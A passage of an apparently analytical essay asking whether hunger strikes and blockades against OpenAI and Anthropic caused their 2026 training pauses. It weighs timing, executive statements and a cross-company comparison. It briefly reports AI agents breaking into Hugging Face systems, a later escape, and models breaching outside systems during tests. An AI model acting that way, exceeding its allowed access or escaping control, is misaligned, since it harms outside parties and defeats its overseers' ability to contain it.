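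But the timing is weak evidence because there were so many protests. Of the 47 days from 20 October to 5 December, 32 fell within two weeks of the start of a protest in the table, so an announcement on a random day would have had about a two-in-three chance of looking like a response to one.

Anthropic was also moving toward a slowdown before the autumn protests. It called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June, and Amodei argued for slowing down in September. When it delayed pretraining, it also transferred a large number of staff, which it is unlikely to have planned in the week after Callender stopped eating.

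Callender did not get what he asked for either. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any one of which would end his fast. The easiest for Anthropic to meet was to put a warning on its products under the heading "AI might kill everyone." Anthropic had already given investors a similar warning in its share prospectus. But Pho found Callender still on strike on 2 December, so the waiting period had not satisfied him and Anthropic had not added the warning.

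A company may refuse even a demand that is easy to meet because giving in might encourage more demands. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that Callender said a fast of more than 40 days would be bad press for Anthropic, and that he planned to take the same demand to OpenAI next. If Anthropic gave in, other people might start fasts too. The owner of five mills has the same reason to refuse a shorter working day at one of them, since workers at the other four might then demand it.

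There is better evidence that Anthropic responded to ordinary criticism. After AI safety advocates attacked its draft federal bill in October, the company promised to revise the language on state laws. The critics were mainly writers and policy advocates who had read the text, and Anthropic answered them directly.

### What executives said, and who gained access

It is hard to find an executive or official who cited radical protest as a reason for a concession. Altman said in August that OpenAI had always promised to act if its models' abilities outstripped its safety work, according to DIGIT. He told TIME that OpenAI decided to slow down because of research showing "various degrees of misalignment," as quoted in Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development*.

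These statements do not rule out an influence from protesters, because an executive who had given in to a blockade would have as much reason to deny it as President Wilson had to deny that the suffrage pickets influenced him. Blaming a security failure is embarrassing for an executive, but it sounds more responsible than giving in to protesters. In Wilson's case we also have Helen Gardener's request for a meeting, but no comparable letter, message or minutes have come out of an AI company.

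The effect on moderates' access is easier to see. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind answered the hunger strikers in 2025, and there is no sign that either company gave other campaigners more access as a result. After the break-in, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved. Executives at other AI companies also publicly asked OpenAI for details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report and published it in August, and the embedded evaluators came later. In each case, access followed the break-in and went to technical experts, not to the moderate campaigners whom radicals are supposed to help.

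### Companies that faced less protest

If radical protest caused the concessions, companies that faced less of it should have conceded less.

| Company | Radical protest | Incidents | Voluntary delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blockades since early 2025 | Break-in at Hugging Face and a later escape | Two training pauses; slower work on Astra; one shelved model |
| Anthropic | Hunger strikes in 2025 and 2026; blocked doors in November 2026 | Models breached outside systems during tests | 14-day waiting period; six-week pretraining delay |
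| Google DeepMind | One hunger strike in 2025 | At least one cyber incident | No comparable delay found |
| Meta | Two activists sprayed chalk on its New York windows in 2025 | A breach during model tests | No comparable delay found |

The two companies with the most protest also delayed the most, which is consistent with protest having an effect, but a sample of four companies is weak evidence. Activists choose their targets, and are likely to pick the best-known companies in San Francisco, where many activists live. The delays could have other causes, since OpenAI had the most serious incident and Anthropic's leaders were already unusually worried about the risks.

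By the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had faced radical protests, but only OpenAI paused its training. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had faced more blockades, but it had faced them for over a year without pausing, and what changed in July was the conduct of its agents.

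### Which pressures cost enough to matter

A blockade by a few people may delay some employees on their way to work. This probably costs an AI company very little, though nobody has published an estimate. The Hugging Face investigation used computing power worth between $4 million and $15 million, according to experts who spoke to Fortune. OpenAI also expected its new controls to add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training. These figures don't include the damage to OpenAI's reputation or the risk that its agents would do something worse next time.

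Opponents of data centres can impose larger costs than a blockade if they persuade local authorities to refuse a project. Transformer cites a report of a "sharp escalation" in this activism in the second quarter of 2025. But a training pause would do little for residents worried about water and electricity. In the decision rule, q would be close to zero, so this pressure is more likely to change where companies build than how fast they train.

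Public opinion is a more plausible influence on executives. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI less favorably, on net, than ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. Altman told TIME that people were "pretty negative on AI." ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) reports that the interview came before OpenAI's planned share sale. A company that wants the public to buy its shares has reason to worry about negative opinion, whether it comes from protests, lost jobs or news of the break-in.

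Elections turn public opinion into laws, and the AI industry has raised large sums to influence them. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the pro-AI super PAC network Leading the Future started with more than $100 million. Anthropic announced its November concessions less than four weeks after the Democrats won Congress. But Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September, so the election may have affected what he offered but wasn't what first led him to consider a slowdown.

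Lawsuits came too late to explain the pauses. California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November 2026, the same day OpenAI signed its agreements with evaluators. But the company may have feared a suit long before then, and the case could eventually make public internal messages showing what worried its executives.

The incidents and the threat of government action therefore seem most likely to have put enough pressure on the companies to make them concede. Radical protest might have contributed indirectly by making the public more worried, but nobody appears to have measured this.

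### The argument over tactics in the AI safety field

AI safety advocates have debated radical tactics without much of this evidence, because many of their arguments predate the concessions. The case for these tactics begins with the bargaining logic of the radical flank effect. Some people who accept this argument want to stay moderate themselves and publicly disown the radicals, while hoping the radicals carry on.

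Others hope to change which policies people take seriously. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that even an ingenious policy will achieve little within today's political limits, so campaigners should make a pause politically thinkable, though they may eventually settle for something else. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* describes how campaigners turn to direct action after powerful interests have ignored their warnings for years.

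Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, offers Insulate Britain as an example. Its members blocked major roads to demand home insulation and were unpopular. Based on its research, her organisation credits them with making insulation a much more prominent issue, after which moderate groups won changes in policy. But unlike an AI company asked to stop training, the British government could insulate homes without losing ground to a rival, and moderate groups offered it practical proposals.

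The main argument against radicals is that outsiders will not distinguish them from the rest of the movement. The writer Anton Leicht warns that a popular movement would risk associating reasonable organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters." The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, evidently took this danger seriously, because it parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after learning that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk.

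Critics also blame the movement's language for violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. PauseAI replies that frightened people are more dangerous when they have no peaceful organisation to join. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, similarly warns that ignoring people's concerns can make them resentful. Both effects are possible, and the case of one suspect who had visited two groups' forums is not enough to tell which is larger.

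Hunger strikes divide even people who share the strikers' fears. In *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, one commenter argued that the 2025 strike would impress only people who already agreed and might encourage others to harm themselves. Another thought the community was far too quick to dismiss such methods. Trazzi, who had attended a brief PauseAI protest, believed that only someone who came back every day would put pressure on a company.

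A further objection is that radicals are unnecessary because AI companies and governments already say they want rules. Advocates working on the inside did win testing and transparency requirements in the United States and Europe. But the Trump administration cancelled the American ones, and the European Union has moved to weaken and delay its own. Anthropic's October draft bill also fell well short of the company's speeches. These are good reasons to keep pressing companies and governments, but advocates can do that without blockades.

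Disappointment with the companies is also changing who protests. In *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, Raemon (2026) wrote on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic could have justified its place at the front of the race by using its influence to argue for much stronger rules. Raemon decided to join the demonstration outside Anthropic's offices because the company had not done this. Anthropic may find it harder to dismiss protesters who once hoped its strategy would work.
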